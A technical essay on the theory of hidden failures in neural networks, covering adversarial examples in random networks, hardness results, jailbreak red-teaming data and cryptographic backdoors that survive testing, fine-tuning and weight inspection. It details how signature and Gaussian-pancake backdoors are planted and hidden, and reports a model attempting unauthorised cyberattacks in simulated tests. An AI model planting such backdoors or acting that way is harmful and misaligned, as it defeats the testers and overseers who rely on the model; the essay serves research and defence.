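Ilan Komargodski, Tal Moran and colleagues proved in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (2014) that obfuscation would also turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Let $Z$ be a program that always answers "no", and let $g$ be the function that turns random bits into a scrambled copy of $Z$. Suppose $g$ isn't one-way, so that an efficient algorithm can usually recover random bits that produce a given scrambled copy. Any 3-SAT formula can be treated as a program that answers "yes" on satisfying assignments, then scrambled and given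 to that algorithm. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, its program computes the same function as $Z$, so the algorithm must succeed about as often as before. Otherwise it could be used to tell the two scrambled programs apart, which obfuscation rules out. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the algorithm always fails, because the scrambled program answers "yes" on some input and no scrambled copy of $Z$ does. Checking whether the algorithm succeeds would therefore decide 3-SAT on every formula. Leaving technicalities about input lengths aside, if obfuscation is possible and 3-SAT is hard in the worst case even for randomised algorithms, then one-way functions exist.

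### If one-way functions did not exist

Suppose there are no one-way functions. A saboteur plants a trigger by running an efficient program on a random seed, and the program outputs a network $M$ and a trigger $x$. The function that maps the seed to $M$ alone is easy to compute, so by assumption a tester who has $M$ can usually find a seed that produces it. The tester then runs the saboteur's program on that seed and gets $M$ again, along with a catastrophic input for it, which may differ from $x$.

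The tester doesn't need to know the saboteur's program in advance, because we can treat a short program as part of the seed. The formal guarantee covers infinitely many network sizes, but perhaps not all of them. Even so, no saboteur could count on knowing a trigger that testers with the weights can't find.

Tampering would also be easier to detect if one-way functions didn't exist. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that if two efficiently sampled distributions are very different but computationally indistinguishable, then pseudorandom generators exist, and therefore so do one-way functions. Without one-way functions, if sabotage substantially changed the distribution of models, some efficient test on the weights would detect it. A tester with only black-box access would gain nothing, because the count for the 128-bit field doesn't depend on any assumption.

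But catastrophic inputs can also arise by accident. An honest training run turns a seed into a network and never outputs a catastrophic input, so recovering the seed would only let the tester train the same network again. In Pessiland, where some NP problems are hard on average even though one-way functions don't exist, accidental catastrophic inputs could still be infeasible to find.

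## Are dangerous inputs hard to find in networks nobody has tampered with?

Complexity theorists have not settled whether accidental catastrophic inputs are hard to find in typical networks, partly because nobody can write down the distribution of networks that training produces. They have instead studied networks whose weights are independent random numbers, as they are just before training starts. In this section, the task is to find a catastrophic input, and "on average" means averaged over networks.

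### One gradient step in a random network

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly so that the network gives a different answer. For instance, a classifier may recognise a photograph of a panda but mislabel a copy that people can't tell apart from the original. The theorems concern networks that output a single number, whose sign is the answer. The tester starts from an ordinary input $x$ and looks for a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign.

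Dangerous inputs are easy to find in most random networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for ReLU networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before. For most inputs $x$ with $d$ coordinates and length $\|x\|$, a change of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips the network's answer. Gradient descent finds this change by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that lowers the output fastest.

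For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough. Their network is

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + a_2\psi(w_2 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden neurons and $\psi$ is the function each neuron applies, such as a ReLU. Each $a_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and each $w_i$ is a random vector of length about 1. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The proof depends on three magnitudes:

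- The output is of order 1. A sum of $k$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt{k}$, and the formula divides by $\sqrt{k}$.
- The gradient also has length of order 1.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. When $\psi$ is smooth, the curvature of $f$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Near $x$, the network is therefore almost linear, with a value and slope of about 1. A step of constant length takes the output past zero long before the curvature matters. For ReLU networks, the fixed direction $a_1 w_1 + \dots + a_k w_k$ can replace the gradient for any input.

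A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ coordinates, and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a step of length 1 changes the image by about a quarter of one percent of its length. A step of the same length in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and changes the output by only about 1/388, so random noise would have to be about as large as the image to flip the answer. A tester who adds random noise would conclude that the network is stable. A tester who has the weights can compute the gradient directly, and one who can only run the network and read its numerical output can estimate the gradient by nudging each coordinate in turn, which takes $d + 1$ runs.

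Later proofs cover more kinds of network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. But they also showed that if the depth grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the earlier restrictions on width. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one step also works in random convolutional networks, the kind often used for images, if the activation is smooth. They point out that the distance can't be much shorter, because even a random linear function needs a change of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

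In all these theorems the "wrong" answer is common, since each sign covers a substantial share of the inputs. But some very rare outputs are just as easy to find, because the gradient leads to them. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it reaches 10, and treat $f$ as exactly linear with slope 1. On a random input, the output is roughly normal with standard deviation 1, so it reaches 10 with probability below $10^{-23}$, and random testing would never find a catastrophic input. The tester can still reach one by moving a distance of about 10 along the gradient, which is less than 3% of the length of the image.

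### Collisions between discrete inputs

Gradient steps require inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which text and bit strings can't. For discrete inputs like these, some searches in random networks appear to be hard. The best-studied example is collision finding, in which the tester looks for two different inputs that give the same output. We can treat the pair as a single input and use a catastrophe detector that returns 1 if the inputs differ and their outputs agree.

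The networks have a single layer. An input is a list of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network multiplies it by a random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, then applies an activation function to each of the $m$ sums, giving $m$ outputs that are also $+1$ or $-1$. We write $\alpha = m/n$. If $\alpha < 1$, there are more possible inputs than possible outputs, so collisions must exist and deciding whether there is one is trivial. Finding one would also be trivial if the inputs could be any real numbers, because linear algebra gives a direction that $A$ maps to zero, and moving an input along it leaves the output unchanged.

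Discrete inputs alone don't make the search hard. When the activation is the sign of each sum, a heuristic called approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates a guess about every input bit, finds collisions for $\alpha$ up to about 1.1. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, studied a square-wave activation, which switches back and forth between $+1$ and $-1$ as the sum increases. Flipping one input bit moves every sum by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so each output has a chance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of changing. The chance that none of the $\alpha n$ outputs changes is about $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$ for some constant $c$. There are only $n$ single flips, and only polynomially many ways to flip a few bits at once. For large $n$, a typical input therefore has no collision nearby, so a search that starts there and changes a few bits will fail.

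Farther away, exponentially many collisions exist, but the algorithms Benedetti and colleagues tried didn't reach most of them. For one setting of the wave's period, message passing stopped working at $\alpha \approx 0.15$, though they calculated that a geometric barrier should appear only from about 0.9. The failure at 0.15 is evidence about message passing, and a better algorithm might work between 0.15 and 0.9.

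In June 2026, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues proved in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* that finding collisions is easy in one parameter range and hard for a class of algorithms in another. The boundary depends on a width $\kappa$, beyond which the activation stops switching. If $\alpha$ is small and $\kappa$ is well below $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, a simple algorithm finds collisions. It goes through the columns of $A$ one at a time and chooses each input bit to raise the sums that are still low, until every sum is above $\kappa$. It builds two inputs this way, with opposite bits in the first block and identical bits afterwards. Both inputs give the same output because the activation is constant above $\kappa$.

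The hard range has $\kappa$ well above $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and an activation that switches sign at many random points between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. In this range, any online algorithm, which fixes each input bit after seeing only the columns up to that point, provably has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a constant fraction of their bits. Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that the search is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms when $\alpha$ is close enough to 1, but they have no proof against algebraic, lattice-based or message-passing methods. For an activation that is $+1$ inside a single window and $-1$ outside, nobody knows whether collisions are hard to find at intermediate widths, such as $\kappa \approx 0.675$ with $\alpha \approx 0.9$. A later section covers certain deep networks with proofs of hardness against all efficient algorithms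 under cryptographic assumptions.

### The overlap gap property

The geometric barrier in both collision papers is the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two sufficiently good solutions are either very similar or very different. Physicists had noticed that the solutions of random K-SAT, the version of 3-SAT with $K$ conditions per clause, split into separate clusters at about the density where algorithms begin to fail. Gamarnik's *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes clustering as only a hypothetical explanation of the hardness, whereas the overlap gap property yields proofs.

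Cliques in random graphs show how such a proof works. The largest clique, or fully connected group, in a random graph on $n$ vertices has about $2\log_2 n$ members, but a simple algorithm finds only about half that many. Richard Karp asked for a better algorithm in 1976, and Gamarnik (2021) called the lack of progress embarrassing in *The Overlap Gap Property*. NP-hardness doesn't explain this gap, because it concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm gets anywhere near the largest clique in every graph, but in random graphs the simple algorithm already gets within a factor of about two.

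Suppose we run a stable algorithm, one whose answer changes only slightly when the graph changes slightly, on a random graph. We then redraw the connections one pair at a time, rerunning the algorithm after each change, until the whole graph is new. The last clique has almost nothing in common with the first, and because the algorithm is stable, the overlap with the first clique shrinks gradually and must at some point be intermediate. But for cliques larger than about $1.71\log_2 n$, intermediate overlaps almost never occur anywhere along this sequence of graphs, so no stable algorithm can reliably find cliques that large. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) notes that comparing several cliques at once lowers the bound to just above $\log_2 n$, which is where the simple algorithm stops.

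The proof for collisions uses several random matrices that share their first columns and differ in the rest. An online algorithm makes the same choices on the shared columns, so its answers for the different matrices partly overlap. If it found a collision for every matrix, the overlaps between those collisions would fall in the forbidden range.

Proofs of this kind need no unproved assumption, not even P ≠ NP, but they rule out only particular classes of algorithms. Li and Schramm (2024) showed in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* that finding the shortest path between two points of a random graph has the property, even though fast algorithms solve it. Two near-shortest paths share either almost none of their edges or all of them. Random systems of true/false linear equations were already known to have the property, and school algebra solves them. Li and Schramm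 also note that the standard argument excludes only stable algorithms with a very high success rate, whereas a red team could use a method that works half the time. Later work removed this limitation for several problems, including cliques.

Weaker forms of clustering are even less reassuring, because a red team needs only one catastrophic input, which needn't be typical. Gamarnik distinguishes cases where all solutions lie in separate clusters from cases where only most of them do. When only most do, an algorithm may find one of the exceptions.

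### Learning a network and searching it

Some theorems show that random networks are hard to learn, which is a different task from finding an input. A learner gets example inputs with their outputs and must produce a program that predicts the outputs for new inputs from the same distribution. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that no efficient learner that must handle every input distribution succeeds on most random networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to tell from satisfiable ones.

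Daniely and Vardi's networks are hard to learn, but a tester who has the weights doesn't need to learn the network. Each network adds up the outputs of its ReLUs and limits the total to between 0 and 1. If an output of 1 is catastrophic, the tester can cause it with one line of code, by feeding in the weights of any one neuron, scaled up enough. That neuron alone then contributes at least 1, and none of the others can contribute a negative amount.

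Learning a network can also be easy when finding its dangerous inputs is hard. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) gives a polynomial-time method for learning random networks of fixed depth to any fixed accuracy, on inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$. This doesn't contradict Daniely and Vardi's theorem, because the theorem allows longer inputs and sets every output weight to 1. But the method's accuracy is an average over inputs. If a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, being completely wrong about an input of probability $2^{-128}$ adds at most $2^{-128}$ to a learned copy's average error, so the copy could be accurate on average and still be useless for finding that input.

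### Red-teaming effort on deployed models

None of these theorems covers trained networks. Experimenters had used a single gradient step to find adversarial examples in trained image classifiers years before anyone proved that this works in random networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues relies on random networks being nearly linear, and they left open whether training preserves that property. For language models, the evidence comes from red teams.

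Much of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Most jailbroken answers aren't catastrophic in the strict sense, but they are failures that developers have tried hard to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government testing, in which the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find them was rising for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, it was 40 times longer for one model than for another released six months earlier.

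Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering effort.

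By July 2026, some searches were failing to find jailbreaks. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, and the cheapest jailbreak cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same means would probably cost more than $14,000. It cautioned that this was "not a certificate of safety", because the result covered only the specific attacks it ran. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who could build on partial successes found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

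These differences are large for a defender but small by the standards of complexity theory. In the black-box search for a secret $k$-bit value, adding between five and six bits makes the search 40 times longer, and adding about eight bits matches the ratio of $14,000 to $58. The comparison is rough because hours and dollars aren't the same as tries, but nothing in these figures suggests that the search is as infeasible as finding a 128-bit secret.

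Some failures can be found without adversarial search. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran before OpenAI released the model. The Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and asked it only to complete them. The model attempted attacks that nobody had authorised, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and every action was simulated. The failures were common enough on ordinary tasks for the testers to compare their rates between models.

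### Plentiful failures and isolated ones

All these searches succeeded where failures were plentiful. A universal jailbreak makes a model fail on a family of requests, so a red team that finds any member of the family has made progress. Attempts that partly work also show an expert what to change next. In a random network, the gradient similarly shows which way to change each input. In the $k$-bit example, by contrast, a wrong guess gives the tester no hint about the secret.

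An input can be close to a failure that is still hard to find. Montanari and Wu describe a geometric argument for why adversarial examples are so common. If each answer covers a fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to the boundary between them. They note that this doesn't explain why adversarial examples are easy to find. They are easy to find because the network is nearly linear. An isolated catastrophic input may be neither close to most inputs nor easy to find, because it covers a negligible share of the inputs and following the network's slope from elsewhere may not lead to it.

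A small change to a random network shows how little one kind of search reveals about the other kind of failure. Take a network $f$ with 128 inputs and add one ReLU:

$$g(x) = f(x) + B\,\sigma(s \cdot x - 127),$$

where $s$ is a list of 128 values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $B$ is a very large number. An output near $B$ is catastrophic. As before, inputs have length $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. At $x = s$ the product $s \cdot x$ is 128, so the extra neuron outputs 1 and the network's output jumps by $B$. The product exceeds 127 only if $x$ is within $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, of $s$. Everywhere else the neuron outputs zero and its gradient is zero too.

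A random input is about 16 away from $s$, and the gradient step that flips the answer has a length of about 1. A tester who starts from random inputs will therefore find the same adversarial examples in $g$ as in $f$, just as easily. Finding or repairing thousands of them wouldn't help the tester guess which network contains the extra neuron. But someone who reads the weights could copy $s$ from the extra neuron, just as they could copy the constant stored openly in the $k$-bit program.

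When developers train a model on the failures that red teams find, they also change what later searches measure. Bubeck and colleagues recall that image classifiers trained to resist one-step attacks became fairly robust to them but still failed when the attacker took several steps, so the training had left failures that a stronger method could find. Similarly, the growing effort needed to jailbreak a model could mean that it has fewer failures, or that it has about as many but the remaining ones are harder to find.

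## Can a backdoor be planted that no feasible amount of testing finds?

A saboteur can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find a trigger, even after reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Finding a trigger and detecting tampering are hard on average over networks, because the saboteur builds each network around a randomly chosen secret.

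In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on past applications that it withheld from the company. But the company has built the classifier so that a small change to any application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, gets the loan approved, and it sells this trick to applicants. Ordinary applications almost never contain the right change, so the accuracy check misses it. The bank wants to know whether a better test would catch it.

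### Training, backdooring and activating

The formal definition involves three efficient algorithms:

- **Train** is the honest training algorithm. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$.
- **Backdoor** takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes an input $x$ and the backdoor key, and returns an input $x'$ within a small distance $\gamma$ of $x$ such that $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$.

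A security parameter $n$ sets how hard the backdoor should be to find. In the constructions below, $n$ is the length in bits of the secret or signature that the model checks. The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces. For black-box undetectability, the tester can only query the classifier, but may choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Measuring accuracy is one possible test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower accuracy.

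### A checksum on the input

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography. The saboteur divides the input's coordinates into $n$ blocks and picks a random secret bit for each. An input passes a checksum if the number of non-negative coordinates in each block is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. The saboteur also picks one coordinate to hold the desired answer. If an input passes, the new network outputs the sign of that coordinate, and otherwise it outputs whatever the original network would have.

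To activate the backdoor, the saboteur gives the answer coordinate the desired sign, then flips the sign of one other coordinate in each block that has the wrong parity. This takes at most $n + 1$ sign changes, and no coordinate changes in magnitude.

For any given input, each block has the right parity with probability one half over the choice of secret bits, so the input passes with probability $2^{-n}$. At a billion queries a second, a tester would take about 32 years to make $10^{18}$ random queries. With $n = 128$, the probability that any of them passes is about 3 in $10^{21}$. Choosing the queries more cleverly doesn't help, because each failed query rules out only one possible secret, as with the $k$-bit field.

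The probability is an average over secrets, so a particular network can behave differently on real data. If all the photographs from some camera happened to have the same parities, either all or none of them would pass. Averaged over secrets, the share of inputs that pass is still $2^{-128}$ for any distribution of inputs.

The checksum has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can copy the secret bits and use the backdoor. An observer can also learn to use it from a few backdoored inputs. An observer who knows the blocks can work out the whole secret from one such input by counting the signs in each block. An observer who doesn't know the blocks can still combine three backdoored inputs into a new one, by making each position non-negative exactly when an odd number of the three are non-negative there. Each block then has the right parity, because adding the same secret bit three times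 modulo 2 gives that bit again.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets people check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, without learning the key. Software companies sign their updates, for example, so that computers can reject forged ones. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key $sk$ and a public verification key $vk$. The second uses $sk$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$. The third takes $vk$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects the signature.

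A one-way function $f$ is enough to build a simple signature scheme. To be able to sign either "yes" or "no", the signer picks two random secrets, $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$, and publishes $f(s_{\text{yes}})$ and $f(s_{\text{no}})$ as the verification key. The signature on "yes" is $s_{\text{yes}}$, which anyone can check by applying $f$. A forger who wants to sign "no" has to invert $f$.

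For a longer message, the signer uses one pair of secrets per bit. Each key is safe for only one message, because someone who has seen signatures on 00 and 11 can combine them to sign 01. More elaborate schemes can sign many messages with one key, and they still assume only that one-way functions exist.

The backdoor needs a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. A forger receives $vk$ and may ask for signatures on any polynomial number of messages, but must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it wasn't given. A new valid signature on a message that was already signed also counts as a forgery.

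### A model that checks signatures

In the signature version of the backdoor, the saboteur treats each input as three parts: a single bit $y$, a block $\sigma$ of $n$ bits, and everything else, $w$. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \text{ under } vk, \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

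The model contains $vk$, and the saboteur keeps $sk$ as the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor on an input, the saboteur sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $(w, y)$ and replaces $\sigma$ with the signature. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the signature could go in their least significant bits. A 512-bit signature and the answer bit would take up 513 of those bits, about half of which would already be right. Flipping each of the others would change one colour value by a single brightness level, which nobody would see. The last few digits of a loan amount can't hold 512 bits, so the bank's form would need a longer field that nobody reads closely.

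The construction works for any classifier $h$, and the saboteur doesn't need the training data. It also works when the output isn't a label. If the model did something catastrophic whenever the signature was valid, the saboteur could turn any input into a catastrophic one by changing at most $n + 1$ bits.

### Turning a tester into a forger

The proof of undetectability shows that any successful tester would also break the signature scheme. Suppose a tester $A$ can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by making queries, with advantage $\varepsilon$. A forger can then use $A$ as follows:

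1. The forger receives a verification key $vk$, but not the signing key.
2. It trains an honest classifier $h$ and builds $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ and $vk$. The signing key isn't needed for this.
3. It runs $A$ and answers its queries with $\tilde{h}$, checking each query for a valid signature.
4. If a query contains one, the forger stops and outputs it.

Until $A$ makes such a query, $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ give it the same answers. $A$'s verdicts can therefore differ by $\varepsilon$ only if $A$ produces a valid signature with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The forger never asked for any signatures, so any valid signature $A$ produces is a forgery. The forger thus succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and its only extra work is the training and one signature check per query. If the scheme is unforgeable, $\varepsilon$ must be negligible.

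A counting argument was enough for the checksum because the tester knew nothing about the secret. Here we need unforgeability, because the tester may know $vk$, which in principle determines all the valid signatures. Unforgeability implies that no efficient search can do much better than random guessing. This holds even if the tester has the full description of $\tilde{h}$, because any input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ contains a valid signature. Reading the weights may therefore reveal that there is a backdoor, but it won't help anyone produce a trigger.

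The same reasoning limits what random sampling can show. If an efficient program could generate realistic user inputs that carried valid signatures with non-negligible probability, it could be used to forge signatures. The tail probability of hitting the backdoor is therefore negligible on any input distribution that an efficient program can sample. But the holder of the signing key can trigger the backdoor at will, so a tiny tail probability on ordinary inputs doesn't protect the bank from the company that trained its model.

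Queries alone also can't feasibly certify that a model resists small changes to its input. Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. The saboteur's version would have one near every input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a procedure that certified robust classifiers and rejected all others would distinguish the saboteur's classifiers from the ideal ones. Because the backdoor is undetectable through queries, no efficient procedure that relies on them can do this.

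### Triggers that observers cannot copy

The bank might catch a few applicants who used the backdoor and study their forms. If the backdoor opened for a single secret value, anyone who saw that value on one form could reuse it. A signature copied from one application won't work on another, because it covers the rest of the form. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison.

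Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They define it by comparing two attackers. Both receive $\tilde{h}$ and try to produce two nearby inputs on which it gives different answers. The first can also ask for backdoored versions of any inputs it likes, though it can't simply hand one of them back. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker without the examples that succeeds almost as often:

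$$\Pr[\text{success with examples}] - \Pr[\text{success without}] \text{ is at most negligible.}$$

The definition is comparative because $h$ may have adversarial examples of its own, which an attacker could find without any help. The published definition has a small gap because it forbids the attacker from reusing a backdoored example as the second input of the pair but not as the first. The attacker could therefore return a backdoored example and its original in reverse order. Forbidding reuse in either position closes the gap.

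The proof shows that an attacker without backdoored examples can make its own. It generates a new key pair, replaces $vk$ in the model with the new verification key, and runs the attacker that receives examples on the altered model. It can answer every request for a backdoored input because it holds the new signing key. By strong unforgeability, the pair of inputs that the attacker with examples produces almost certainly contains no new valid signature. Any difference between the model's answers on the two inputs must then come from $h$, so the same pair also works on the original $\tilde{h}$, and the examples gave no real advantage.

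Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. A decoder extracts a message and signature from chosen pixels, and if the signature is valid, the program alters the classifier's scores. The classifier needs no retraining, so its ordinary accuracy doesn't change. But the signature covers only some text and the image's true label, not the rest of the image, so someone who saw one doctored photograph could copy its message and signature into most others. Non-replicability is supposed to prevent this. The paper also proposes benign uses for the mechanism, such as proving who owns a model or tracing which user leaked it.

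### Surviving further training

The bank might train the classifier a little further on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. This training normally uses gradient descent, which changes each weight according to its gradient. The gradient measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's errors. If a weight's gradient is zero, the training leaves that weight unchanged.

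Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network built from threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, can be made immune to gradient descent. The saboteur places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. The new network computes the same function, is about three times as large and has one more layer. Changing one weight in one copy can change at most one vote, which doesn't affect the majority. The final unit also tolerates small changes, because it tests whether the votes add up to at least 1.5 and the sum is always 0 or 3. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, so gradient descent never changes the network.

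The theorem guarantees this immunity only if the loss depends on the weights solely through the network's outputs. That excludes weight decay, which developers often add to shrink all weights slightly at every step. The theorem also covers only changes to one weight at a time, so adding random noise to all the weights could alter two copies at once and change the vote. And a bank that tried to train such a network would notice that it learned nothing, which is why developers rarely use threshold units in networks they train by gradient descent.

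A saboteur would do better to protect only the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this protection. The bank can't produce valid signatures, so its training data contains none, and the checking part stays switched off. If that part ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, the gradient for all the weights inside it is zero. Similarly, training on inputs far from the secret $s$ wouldn't change the weights of the extra ReLU that the previous section added to a random network. But the units that combine the signature check with the classifier's ordinary answer are active on every input, so further training can change them. The informal argument therefore doesn't show that the backdoor would survive.

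### From the theorem to real models

The saboteur in this theorem controls the finished model. Honest training involves no signing key, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would produce a signature check by accident. A company that had to prove it had run an agreed training algorithm honestly couldn't insert this backdoor afterwards. Saboteurs who can only tamper with the training data may have less power. In experiments in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), defenders with comparable labelled examples learned to recognise the triggers of three such attacks about as accurately as the attackers could.

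Saboteurs have used signature-style backdoors in ordinary software. In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on servers. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces how Jia Tan had contributed to the project since 2021 and become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan had also persuaded the people running Google's automated testing service, which feeds programs unusual inputs to find errors, to switch off a feature that the backdoor relied on. The backdoor responded only to the holder of a particular private key, and an infected server behaved normally for everyone else, so a remote scan couldn't reliably identify it.

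Side effects, rather than a trigger, led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the investigation began with logins that used a lot of processor time and errors from a memory-checking program. Black-box undetectability covers only a model's outputs, so a tester who can also measure running time or memory may notice something that no query would reveal. In a large AI model, however, one signature check would add very little computation.

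The guarantee also holds only until someone breaks the signature scheme. Anyone who could read the backdoored model's verification key could then produce triggers. A saboteur can choose almost any signature scheme at the outset but can't replace it once the bank has the model. The experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, despite the government warnings about encryption in December 2026.

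Someone who knows which input coordinates hold the signature can disable the backdoor without breaking anything. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) suggests overwriting those coordinates with zeros or random bits before each run. The paper is a set of notes from an MIT lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-authored the theorem. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input can also help if the changes that trigger the backdoor are small enough. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that for some kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

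A bank with white-box access may not need any of these defences, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide the signature check in their basic construction. A bank that found the check could delete it. They also describe lattice-based signatures that a network can check in only four layers, which might look more like the result of ordinary training. They have no proof that someone reading the weights would miss this check, though other constructions do come with such proofs.

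## Can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who reads the weights?

In some kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. A reader of the weights may notice the signature check in the previous section's backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues also built two backdoors that no efficient tester can detect, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The tester's task here is mainly to detect tampering, which is hard on average over the trainer's random choices. Finding bad inputs in the tampered network is a separate task, and the tester can often do it in these two cases.

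### Cosine networks with a secret key

Both backdoors apply to networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights that combine the hidden neurons into an answer. In the version called random Fourier features, each hidden neuron computes a cosine:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

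Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each $b_i$ is a random shift between 0 and 1, and training sets the $w_i$.

The saboteur picks a secret key $s$ and draws the $g_i$ so that every product $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the saboteur adds $s$ to the input. This shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, whatever the $w_i$ are, unless it was already almost zero. So the backdoor works with any method of training the final layer, including methods meant to resist adversarial examples.

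To see why the weights look random, suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates and the key $s$ has length 20 and involves 100 of them. In an honest network, $g_i \cdot s$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 20. In the tampered network, it follows almost the same curve, but the values bunch at $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.5$ and so on. The weights therefore lie in thin parallel layers stacked along $s$, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are so close together that the mean and variance along $s$ hardly change, so a tester who looks for a direction with unusual variance finds nothing. In directions perpendicular to $s$, the weights are exactly normally distributed. Along a direction that differs from $s$ by even 2% of its length, the layers blur together almost completely.

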